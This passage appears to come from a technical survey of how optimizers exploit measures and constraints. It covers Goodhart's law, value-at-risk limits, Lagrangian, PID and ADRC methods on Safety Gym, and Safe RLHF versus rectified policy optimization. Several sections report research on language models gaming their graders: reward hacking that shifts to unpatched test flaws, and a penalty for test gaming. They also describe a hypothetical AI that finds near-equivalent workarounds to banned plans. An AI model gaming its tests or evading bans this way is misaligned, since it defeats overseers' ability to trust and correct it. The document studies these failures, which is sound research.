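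The *regressional* kind requires only random error in the measure. If the measured value M is the true value G plus a random error, choosing options with high M favors large positive errors as well as high G. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, options with M = 4 have an average G of only 2. In the *extremal* kind, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

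In the *causal* kind, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything, which is the last of the routes above. The *adversarial* kind involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant model such an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. Training on reward minus a weighted penalty has the same form, so the bounty is a fair model of a penalty in training, even if the optimizer has no intent like the breeders'.

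The harm from a stronger search depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect: the measure overstates the gains, but gains remain. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the measure.

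A cruder case shows why. Suppose a measurement overstates the value of one option in a thousand by 100 to 1,000 points and is exact for the rest, and true values rarely differ by more than 3 points. A search through ten options almost always returns the one with the highest true value. A search through ten thousand will usually include about ten mismeasured options, and it almost always returns the one with the largest error. On average, that option's true value is no better than that of an option picked at random, so the stronger optimizer gets a worse result.

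### A cap on the probability of large losses

Banks often limit traders by *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a set probability α. A limit on VaR caps the probability of a large loss. This is an expected constraint because, if each outcome scores 1 when the trader's final wealth is below a floor and 0 otherwise, the average score may not exceed α.

Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out what a rational trader does under such a cap in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*. In a small example, a trader starts with 100 and can buy claims that each pay 1 in one of three kinds of year. The trader's utility is the logarithm of final wealth, so without a limit the best plan is to spend 75, 20 and 5 on claims for the three kinds of year, in proportion to their probabilities.

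| | Good year | Poor year | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Price of a claim that pays 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Final wealth, no limit | 125 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Final wealth, at most a 5% chance of ending below 80 | 118.75 | 80 | 47.5 |
| Final wealth, value of shortfalls below 80 at most 2 | 116.7 | 80 | 60 |

Without a limit, the trader ends below 80 in a quarter of all years. The VaR limit allows this in only 5 percent of years, so the trader raises the poor year's outcome to 80. This costs 4 more, which the trader takes from the other two claims. Large losses are now rarer, but the largest loss is bigger because the disaster year leaves the trader with 47.5 instead of 50.

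Basak and Shapiro proved this for a general market. In good states, the trader behaves like one without a limit but with a little less to spend. In intermediate states, the trader holds wealth exactly at the floor. The trader leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured because protection costs most there per unit of probability. The trader's tastes don't affect which states are left uninsured.

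In their calculations, the VaR trader's losses in the worst states were 1 to 10 percent larger than those of a trader with no limit. In many realistic cases, they were two to ten times those of a trader with a limit on the expected size of losses, like the one in the table's last row. With a cautious trader and a short horizon, losses under the two limits were nearly equal.

Later work narrowed the result. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argue that it comes from checking the limit only against final wealth. They find that when the firm re-evaluates VaR continually, as is common practice, a trader with a limit always takes less risk than one without, and extreme losses become less likely. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds that sudden price jumps push an investor under a VaR limit towards insurance, which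 also eases the problem.

The trader's incentives matter as much as the timing. A trader who shares in profits and can walk away from ruin hardly cares whether a loss is large or enormous. Suppose the trader's pain from a loss equals the square root of the loss. The expected pain is then 0.1 for a 1 percent chance of losing 100, but only 0.01 for a 0.01 percent chance of losing 10,000. The average loss over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, called *expected shortfall*, is 100 in both cases. The trader can therefore meet a limit on expected shortfall by making disasters rarer but larger.

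Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, report that for such traders a one-off limit on either VaR or expected shortfall has no effect on the utility they can reach. Continual limits do work if they are strict enough relative to the asset's return per unit of risk. But they argue that even a continual expected-shortfall limit may fail if the trader can also buy and sell derivatives, because rolling over risky options keeps the measured risk within bounds at every moment. This matters for policy because the Basel III banking rules replaced VaR with expected shortfall for market risk to better capture extreme losses, as *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) recounts.

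### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who notice a workaround usually ban it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the optimizer often then adopts a very similar workaround that the ban doesn't cover.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose objective is human happiness. At first its best plans are harmless, like telling jokes. As the AI grows more capable, it becomes able to give people heroin, and that plan scores highest. The programmers subtract 100 points for heroin, so the AI chooses cocaine. They ban all the listed drugs, and it chooses a new one. They ban forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the best plan becomes building a separate machine that administers heroin. The next plans are to pay humans to administer it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Once the programmers penalize that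 too, the AI goes back to harmless help until it can alter brains directly.

In round i, the objective U_i has a best option X_i that people find unacceptable. They add a penalty P_i to get U_{i+1}, and the new best option looks fine. When the range of options widens, the best one becomes X_{i+1}, which resembles X_i but lies just outside what P_i covers. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that this happens because the banned behaviour probably scored highly, and similar behaviours share most of the features that made it do so. The penalty doesn't change how those features are scored.

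The argument applies only under three conditions, most of which the article states. First, there must be an option nearly equivalent to the banned one. In tic-tac-toe, no other square works almost like the centre, so a ban on the centre is effective. Second, the original incentive must remain after the ban, which happens when designers can't say exactly what they value. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules define a win completely. Third, the search must be good enough to find the near-equivalent option.

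Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that reasonable people won't build systems that maximize something minus an ad hoc penalty, because such designs look doomed from the start. The article's author replied that other designs would probably also take a maximum over a rich set of options. Christiano was too optimistic that people won't build such systems, since constrained reinforcement learning maximizes reward minus a weighted penalty. But the penalized quantity is often physical, such as temperature or torque, and has far fewer near-equivalents than "administering drugs".

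*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested this idea directly. The researchers started with a model that had learned to exploit three kinds of flaw in the tests that graded it and had a hacking rate of about 40 percent. They continued training copies of the model, each with two of the three flaws patched. In each copy, hacking concentrated on the remaining flaw. Signs of reasoning about that exploit rose 12 to 17 training steps before the behaviour did.

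### When a limit does change behaviour

A limit produces the intended change when the optimizer loses less reward by making that change than by using any workaround it can find. Designers can sometimes arrange this by leaving only one way to lower the measured number. In the continual-limit models, a trader who holds a single risky asset can reduce measured risk only by holding less of it, so a strict limit works until the trader can also use derivatives to reduce measured risk. Arbital recommends a related approach for AI: permitting only a list of known strategies instead of banning known bad ones from an open-ended set.

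Another remedy is to include the intended effect in the measure. In the biography example, a second target for family life in the women's biographies would remove that stereotype and add 0.22 to the divergence. It would not correct other stereotypes, such as crediting a woman's discoveries to a colleague, because texts with the same measured features keep their relative probabilities. To limit large losses, the measure has to take their size into account. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) shows that, in reasonable markets, limits based on an ordinary risk-averse utility can restrain even traders who are indifferent to ruin.

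If designers can detect a workaround, they can also penalize it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed penalty whenever it detected a language model gaming its tests during training. The model's true performance recovered and kept improving. As the penalty rose, the rate of gaming also fell on coding tasks outside the training set, from 38 to 15 percent on one benchmark and from 14 to 3 percent on another. A model that had only learned to avoid the penalized cases would probably not improve on both.

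Removing the incentive also works, though it may not erase what the model has learned. When *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* switched a copy of its model to the true reward, exploitation fell. But direct probes still elicited the exploit reasoning about as strongly as before, which fits how quickly the hacking later returned. Random rewards brought the probe signal back to its baseline within 70 steps, presumably because no strategy could increase the reward any longer.

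## Benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning: oscillation and its remedies

Most of the evidence on how well a multiplier keeps an average within its limit in practice comes from simulated robots. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, the first widely used set of tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

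In a typical Safety Gym task, a robot crosses an open floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robots range from a simple point-like one to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. When the robot reaches its goal, a new one appears at a random place, and the episode continues for 1,000 steps. Hazards are scattered across the floor, often on the direct route. Crossing a hazard doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, but each step in contact with it usually adds 1 to the cost. The 18 benchmark tasks have a new layout in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

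*Safety Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this work with a larger suite, usually written Safety-Gymnasium, and a companion library of 16 algorithms, SafePO. The suite includes running robots such as Hopper and Ant, which earn reward for moving forward quickly and incur cost when they exceed a speed limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation gives a default limit on average cost of 25 per episode, which most papers also use. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, this limit allows contact in 2.5 percent of steps.

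Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward and cost, along with the average cost over all of training. They include the last figure because a robot learning in the real world can injure someone before training ends. Later papers often add the *violation rate*, the share of training measurements above the limit, and the *violation magnitude*, the average size of the excess.

These figures measure whether training holds the average cost at its limit, and how steadily. They provide little evidence about evasion, because the simulator computes the cost from the true positions and speeds of everything in the scene. The robot can lower its cost only by touching fewer hazards or slowing down. It has no equivalent of the trick in Osei's cleaning simulation, where covering dirt had the same effect on the sensor as removing it.

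Ray and colleagues address the objection that a badly designed cost function only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a penalty for hitting a person is useful whatever the robot is building. Both points are plausible, but Safety Gym can't test them because its designers supply the correct cost function.

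In the first experiments on the benchmark, Ray and colleagues compared the ordinary multiplier with Constrained Policy Optimization, a more complex method that calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. To their surprise, the complex method did worse. The multiplier therefore became the standard baseline, and other researchers worked on fixing its main fault, that the cost swings around the limit during training.

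### Why the cost swings

For a measured average cost C, the standard update of the multiplier is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\}$$

As long as λ stays above zero, its value after k updates is

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (C_j - d)$$

The multiplier is therefore a running total of past errors, scaled by the step size η. Control engineers call this *integral control*. It usefully prevents λ from settling while any excess remains, but it also makes λ depend more on past costs than on the current cost. If the cost exceeds the limit d for 50 updates and then drops to exactly d, λ stays at its peak and begins to fall only once the cost is below d.

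A simple model shows what follows. Let x = C − d be the excess cost, and let λ̃ be the multiplier's distance from its equilibrium value, at which training neither raises nor lowers the cost. Suppose that training changes the cost at a rate proportional to λ̃, with a constant b. If we treat the updates as continuous time, then

$$x' = -b\tilde\lambda, \qquad \tilde\lambda' = \eta x$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

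$$x'' = -b\tilde\lambda' = -b\eta x$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever with a period of 2π/√(bη). With b = 1 and η = 0.01, the period is about 63 updates.

Suppose the limit is 25, the equilibrium multiplier is 2, and training starts with a cost of 25 and a multiplier of 0. The solution is x = 20 sin(0.1t), and one cycle looks like this:

| Update | Cost | Multiplier |
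|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 16 | 45 | 2 |
| 31 | 25 | 4 |
| 47 | 5 | 2 |
| 63 | 25 | 0 |

At update 16 the multiplier has reached the right value, but the cost is at its highest. At update 31 the cost is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is twice what it should be, so the cost keeps falling. The average cost over the whole cycle is still exactly 25.

In the late 1980s, John Platt and Alan Barr showed that a system learning with a multiplier behaves like an oscillator whose damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If the damping is positive in every direction, the system settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint. The step size η affects how fast the system oscillates and how long it takes to settle. The simple model has no curvature and so no damping, much like a task in which the best policy changes abruptly at a single value of the multiplier.

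### Adding a brake

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard update is integral control and adopted the usual engineering remedy, a *PID controller*. It adds two terms to the integral: a proportional term that responds to the current error and a derivative term that responds to the error's rate of change.

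With a proportional term of strength K, the multiplier's distance from equilibrium becomes λ̃ = Kx + z, where z is the accumulated part and z′ = ηx. Substituting this into x′ = −bλ̃ and differentiating gives

$$x'' + bKx' + b\eta x = 0$$

The middle term acts like friction. The cost stops oscillating when K reaches 2√(η/b), a condition called *critical damping*. For b = 1 and η = 0.01, this value is K = 0.2. In the example above, the cost then peaks at about 32 instead of 45 and declines towards 25 without dropping below it. With half as much damping (K = 0.1), the cost still swings above and below the limit, but each swing is about 16 percent as large as the previous one in the opposite direction.

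The proportional term alone can't keep the cost at the limit. If λ were just Kx, with K = 0.2, the cost would have to stay 10 above the limit to hold λ at 2. The integral term removes this excess by growing until the cost reaches the limit.

The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues ignore falling costs in this term, so it never discourages an improvement. Their full rule is

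$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D\partial\}$$

where Δ is the current excess C − d, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard method, with K_I in the role of η.

### Delay, noise and windup

Real training differs from the simple model in ways that make all three terms harder to set. One difference is delay. Suppose training proceeds in separate rounds, and the cost and the multiplier each respond to the other's value from the previous round. In the undamped example, this lag makes each cycle about 37 percent larger than the last, as long as λ stays above zero. Even with the proportional term at K = 0.2, the oscillation returns and grows if cost measurements arrive more than about six updates late.

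Noise limits how strong the proportional term can be. The estimated average cost varies even when the policy doesn't change. If the estimate is off by 10, a proportional term of 0.2 moves the multiplier by 2 at once, while an integral term with η = 0.01 moves it by only 0.1. A derivative term is even more sensitive to noise, because the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either of them. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the measurements used in the proportional and derivative terms. The *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation for OmniSafe, another library of safe-learning algorithms, describes PID settings for this smoothing, the interval over which the code measures the change in cost, and the largest allowed penalty.

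*Windup* is the build-up of error while the controller can't yet correct it. Suppose an untrained robot has a cost of 75 and needs 200 updates to learn to steer around hazards, however large the penalty. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, the multiplier reaches 100 in that time. If the robot then avoids every hazard, its cost is 0, only 25 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by just 0.25 per update. The multiplier needs 392 more updates to fall back to 2, and the robot has little incentive to pursue its task until the multiplier has fallen a long way.

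Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, met this problem when the limit was tight and the first policy was unsafe. They replaced the running total with a weighted average of past errors that gives older errors less and less weight. In the example, the average would level off at 50, while the running total would reach 10,000. But the average drifts to zero when the cost stays at the limit, so the multiplier stays positive only if the cost remains somewhat above the limit.

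Windup can also occur in the other direction. If the accumulated error could go negative, a robot that stayed well below the limit for a long time could later exceed it for many updates before any penalty returned. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by applying the floor at zero to the accumulated error itself. A cap on the penalty is less effective against windup if it applies only to λ, because the accumulated error can keep growing.

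### What PID control achieved in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm that keeps each policy update small. With the standard multiplier update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym tasks. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the simple model.

In a task where the Doggo robot had to press buttons, a proportional term removed the oscillation at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200, while reward remained good. A derivative term then removed the remaining overshoot. In each of four tasks with robots of different complexity, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of K_I, up to about 0.1.

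Above that value, the integral term acted fast enough to suppress the oscillation on its own. This agrees with the model, in which a higher η makes the swings shorter and smaller. But in the button task the multiplier then jumped between extremes, so the agent trained almost entirely on reward at some updates and almost entirely on cost at others. This lowered its final reward. With a moderate integral term and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent could improve at its task in every round.

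The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy doesn't change, but the right multiplier becomes ten times as large, so the old settings respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. On a simple navigation task with a limit of 25, training then went almost identically whether they divided the rewards by 10, left them alone or multiplied them by 10.

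They chose their settings by hand, and *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists the extra settings as a drawback of PID control. The standard update has the same problem on a smaller scale. The OmniSafe *Lagrangian Methods* guide notes that engineers often have to set its initial multiplier and step size by hand.

### A broader test of the standard update

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found no consistent advantage for PID control. They presented an earlier version at a workshop at EurIPS, a European machine-learning conference, and expanded the study in March 2026.

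The expanded study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. The team first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map how much reward is available at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with the standard update and a PID update. All agents used PPO. Each result averages ten training runs of 35 million steps, and the study took 2,480 runs in total.

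Each task had two limits, which makes 16 combinations. The standard update kept the average cost at the end of training within the limit in 12 of them, compared with 9 for PID and 9 for the fixed multiplier. Some of the failures were tiny, such as an average of 25.35 against a limit of 25. Others were large. On PointGoal1, in which the point-like robot navigates to goals, the results were:

| Update | Limit 10: reward | Limit 10: cost | Limit 25: reward | Limit 25: cost |
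|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Standard | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

At a cost limit of 10, PID control got more than three times as much reward as the standard update, but only because its cost was nearly three times the limit.

This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration. They set the derivative term to zero and the proportional and integral terms to 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues mostly used proportional terms of 0.25 and 1. With a proportional term of 0.0001, exceeding the limit by 20 immediately raises the multiplier by only 0.002. In the simple model with b = 1, an integral term of 0.0001 needs a proportional term of 0.02 for critical damping, which is 200 times the value Spoor and colleagues used. They describe their configuration as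 the most common one in practice and acknowledge that a wider search would be more informative.

More generally, the study found that testing at a single limit can give a misleading picture of a method. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the standard update's reward by about 70 percent. In other tasks, tightening the limit within certain ranges reduces reward very little. The ranking of the methods changed with the limit as well as the task, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits, and suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

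Fixed multipliers were also unreliable. In one navigation task, the multiplier selected for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of only 4.8. Results varied so much between training runs that a method with a good average could still produce individual agents that broke the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

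In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) applied a different control-engineering technique. *Active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC) treats everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost as a single unknown, called the disturbance. The disturbance includes noise, the agent's search for reward and changes in what the agent has learned. A small program called an observer estimates the disturbance from the cost and its rate of change, and the controller compensates for it.

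The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target that starts at the initial cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost is steady at 75 when training starts, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per update, the target is about 45 after 20 updates and 27 after 50. This allows some violation early in training, which prevents the large initial error that causes windup.

ADRC is closer to PID control than the description suggests. When Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer's estimate into their rule, they again get proportional, integral and derivative terms, applied to the distance from the moving target. The strengths of all three partly depend on the observer's speed. Zhang and colleagues calculate a minimum safe speed from how the cost changes during training, which spares engineers some tuning. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that ADRC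 tracks disturbances more accurately than integral control.

They tested the method with four training algorithms. PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's experience. DDPG and TD3 are *off-policy*, so they also reuse stored experience from earlier policies. The table gives the violation rate, in percent, on two tasks. In CarPush, a car pushes a box, and in RacecarGoal, a racing car navigates to goals.

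| Algorithm | CarPush: standard | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: standard | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row. But with the two off-policy algorithms on RacecarGoal, its lead over PID control was no larger than the variation between runs. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in violations of up to 74 percent, is the best case.

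A violation rate also depends on both how steady the cost is and how far below the limit a method keeps it. If measurements scatter evenly around the limit, half of them exceed it, however small the scatter. To get well below 50 percent, a method usually has to keep the average cost below the limit. With TRPO on CarPush, ADRC had an average cost of 20.5, compared with 25.8 for PID control, so some of its advantage came from keeping the average lower. Its violation magnitude was also lower, at 3.4 compared with 7.3.

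The extra caution didn't always reduce reward. In a swimming task, agents trained using TRPO with ADRC broke the limit about a third as often as those using TRPO with PID control, and ended with a higher reward (36.3 compared with 28.7). With PPO, ADRC halved the violation rate, but reward was slightly lower (29.4 compared with 30.1).

Zhang and colleagues call ADRC robust to its settings because every setting they tried beat both baselines, but the settings still made a large difference. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate ranged from 20 to 70 percent as they changed the strength of the response to the current error from 0.01 to 1. PID control had a rate of 79 percent in the same test. Removing the moving target raised ADRC's rate from 33 to 65 percent, while removing the observer's contribution raised it to 54, so the moving target reduced violations at least as much as the observer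 did. The baselines' rates also varied between tests. With TRPO on this task, the standard update had a rate of 64 percent in the main comparison and 87 percent in the sensitivity test.

### Guidance that returns at full strength

*Safety-guiding policy constraint* (SGPC), a method for off-policy training, addresses a different part of the cycle. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) argue that once the multiplier λ has brought the cost below the limit, λ falls, reward dominates training again, and the policy moves back across the boundary. Off-policy training makes this worse because the agent relies on estimates of future reward that it may have learned mostly from unsafe behaviour, and these can be wrong once the policy becomes safe.

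SGPC adds a step to each policy update. For each stored situation, it randomly generates a few dozen slight variations on the policy's proposed action and uses the learned cost estimate to predict the future cost of each. It then picks the variation that best combines a small change with little predicted cost above the limit, and training pulls the policy towards it. If no variation is enough of an improvement, the step does nothing. The robot always carries out the policy's own action, so SGPC aids training but doesn't act as a safety filter.

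A second multiplier, μ, sets the strength of this pull. It rises whenever the program finds a safer alternative and otherwise stays the same, whereas λ falls when the policy complies. If the policy drifts back towards the boundary, the pull resumes at the strength it had already reached.

Liu and colleagues added SGPC to TD3 and to SAC, another off-policy algorithm, and tested both on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The baselines were the same two algorithms with either the standard update or PID control, plus CVPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Each figure comes from 100 test episodes for each of five trained agents.

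At the usual limit of 25, both SGPC versions kept the average cost within the limit on all eight tasks, but none of the baselines did. SAC exceeded the limit on four tasks with the standard update and on three with PID control. CVPO came closest, with an average of 25.1 on one task. The worst failure was SAC with the standard update on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where the cost averaged 195 and varied enormously. SAC with SGPC had a cost of zero on that task and earned a reward of 2,658, compared with 3,322 for the standard update.

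In some tasks SGPC improved both reward and cost. On Ant, SAC with SGPC had the highest reward of any method, 2,886, with an average cost of 7. The best baseline had a reward of 2,540 and a cost of 20. In other tasks SGPC was safer but had a lower reward. On PointButton1, where the robot has to press buttons, SAC with SGPC had a reward of 29.4, while TD3 with PID control reached 35.2 at a cost of 20.5, which was also within the limit.

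The SGPC agents' average costs ranged from 0 to 15.6, well below the limit of 25. An optimal policy would normally reach the limit if a higher cost allowed a higher reward. The SGPC agents probably stayed below it because SGPC compares the predicted cost in each sampled situation with the limit, which is stricter than limiting the average. The stricter limit may suit a robot's operators, but it means SGPC and the baselines aren't solving quite the same problem.

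The method wasn't very sensitive to the settings that Liu and colleagues varied. Costs generally stayed low when they varied the typical size of the alterations from 0.02 to 0.5, and trying more alternatives per update didn't consistently help. They did not compare SGPC with ADRC, and the two papers report on different combinations of tasks and algorithms, so there is no good basis for ranking the two methods.

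In tests with tighter limits, SGPC helped more on Hopper, a one-legged robot, than on PointGoal1. On Hopper, with a cost limit of 5, TD3 had an average cost of 390 with the standard update, 79 with PID control and 0.5 with SGPC, which also earned the most reward. On PointGoal1, all three methods stayed within the same limit. PID control earned a reward of 22.8 with a cost of 3.4, and SGPC earned 22.1 with a cost of 3.0.

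## When safe cases pay for unsafe ones

In Safety Gym, an episode's cost can't fall below zero. If the limit on average cost is 25, an episode in which the robot avoids every hazard lets the other episodes exceed that limit by a total of only 25. Cost signals for training language models often have no such floor, so a very cautious answer can score far below zero and offset several harmful answers in the average.

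### Safe RLHF

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

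In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated this conflict as a constrained optimization problem. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmfulness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C, which should give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The labels set the boundary at zero, and the rankings order the answers on each side of it, so the safer of two safe answers gets the lower cost.

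The team's original goal was a per-case constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model might give. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible answers, they replaced it with an expected constraint:

$$\text{maximize}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

The limit d is zero, or lower if developers want a margin.

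In each round of training, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase R − λC. The usual rule then updates the multiplier λ.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds, each with newly collected preferences and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still made the model give harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the model's answers after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca. In a separate test, seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier.

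Training with an expected constraint can therefore end with few harmful answers. But the limit doesn't require that, and the attack prompts and new rounds of feedback are probably part of the reason.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) coined the term *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It means that a constraint on expected cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

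The multiplier λ gives equal weight to equal cost reductions, so it doesn't stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. Lowering the cost of the safe answer from −10 to −11 raises R − λC by as much as lowering the cost of the unsafe answer from 5 to 4. Suppose a more emphatic refusal would lower the safe answer's cost by 3 with almost no loss of reward, while removing dangerous details would lower the unsafe answer's cost by 3 but make it much less helpful. Optimization then favors the more emphatic refusal. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ also falls, which weakens the incentive to reduce any cost.

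Peng and colleagues looked for this in training. They chose sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above the limit, close to it or below it. On the set where the average started below the limit, nearly half of the model's answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer, because its average cost already satisfied the constraint and training could concentrate on helpfulness. In supplementary runs, repeated with five random seeds, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end, compared with only a few under the team's own method.

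### No credit for extra safety

That method, *rectified policy optimization* (RePO), replaces each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\big] = 0$$

The two answers in the example now count as 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. No answer can count as less than zero, so the average is zero only if every answer is safe. Like the requirement that a model write only about sports, this is a per-case constraint written as an average.

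The usual theory of multipliers doesn't cover this constraint, because Slater's condition requires a policy whose rectified average is strictly below zero, and no such policy can exist. RePO therefore raises λ in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap, and never lowers it, rather than looking for an equilibrium value. Before each update, the algorithm also separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Unsafe answers train the model on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), while safe answers train it for helpfulness alone, so making a safe answer safer earns no extra reward.

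Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Both baselines use expected constraints. In the table, the change in helpfulness is measured as the change in average reward from the starting model.

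| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
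| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When Llama was trained with Safe RLHF, its safe answers clearly offset its unsafe ones. The average cost of its answers was −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but the cost model still rated 23 percent of them unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9 percent, and on Alpaca from 9 to 4 percent. SACPO made Llama more helpful than the other methods, but even its average cost was above the limit.

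The comparison isolates the effect of rectification less cleanly than Peng and colleagues suggest. For Alpaca, their Safe RLHF baseline was the model that Dai and colleagues released after their first round, not the third. For Llama, they trained both models themselves but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO. The cost model that graded RePO's answers had also guided its training. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, also rated RePO safest, on a mostly different set of prompts. But it still judged 28 percent of the Alpaca version's answers and 31 percent of the Llama version's unsafe, so RePO comes closer to making every answer safe but does not achieve it.

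### More confidence in the average

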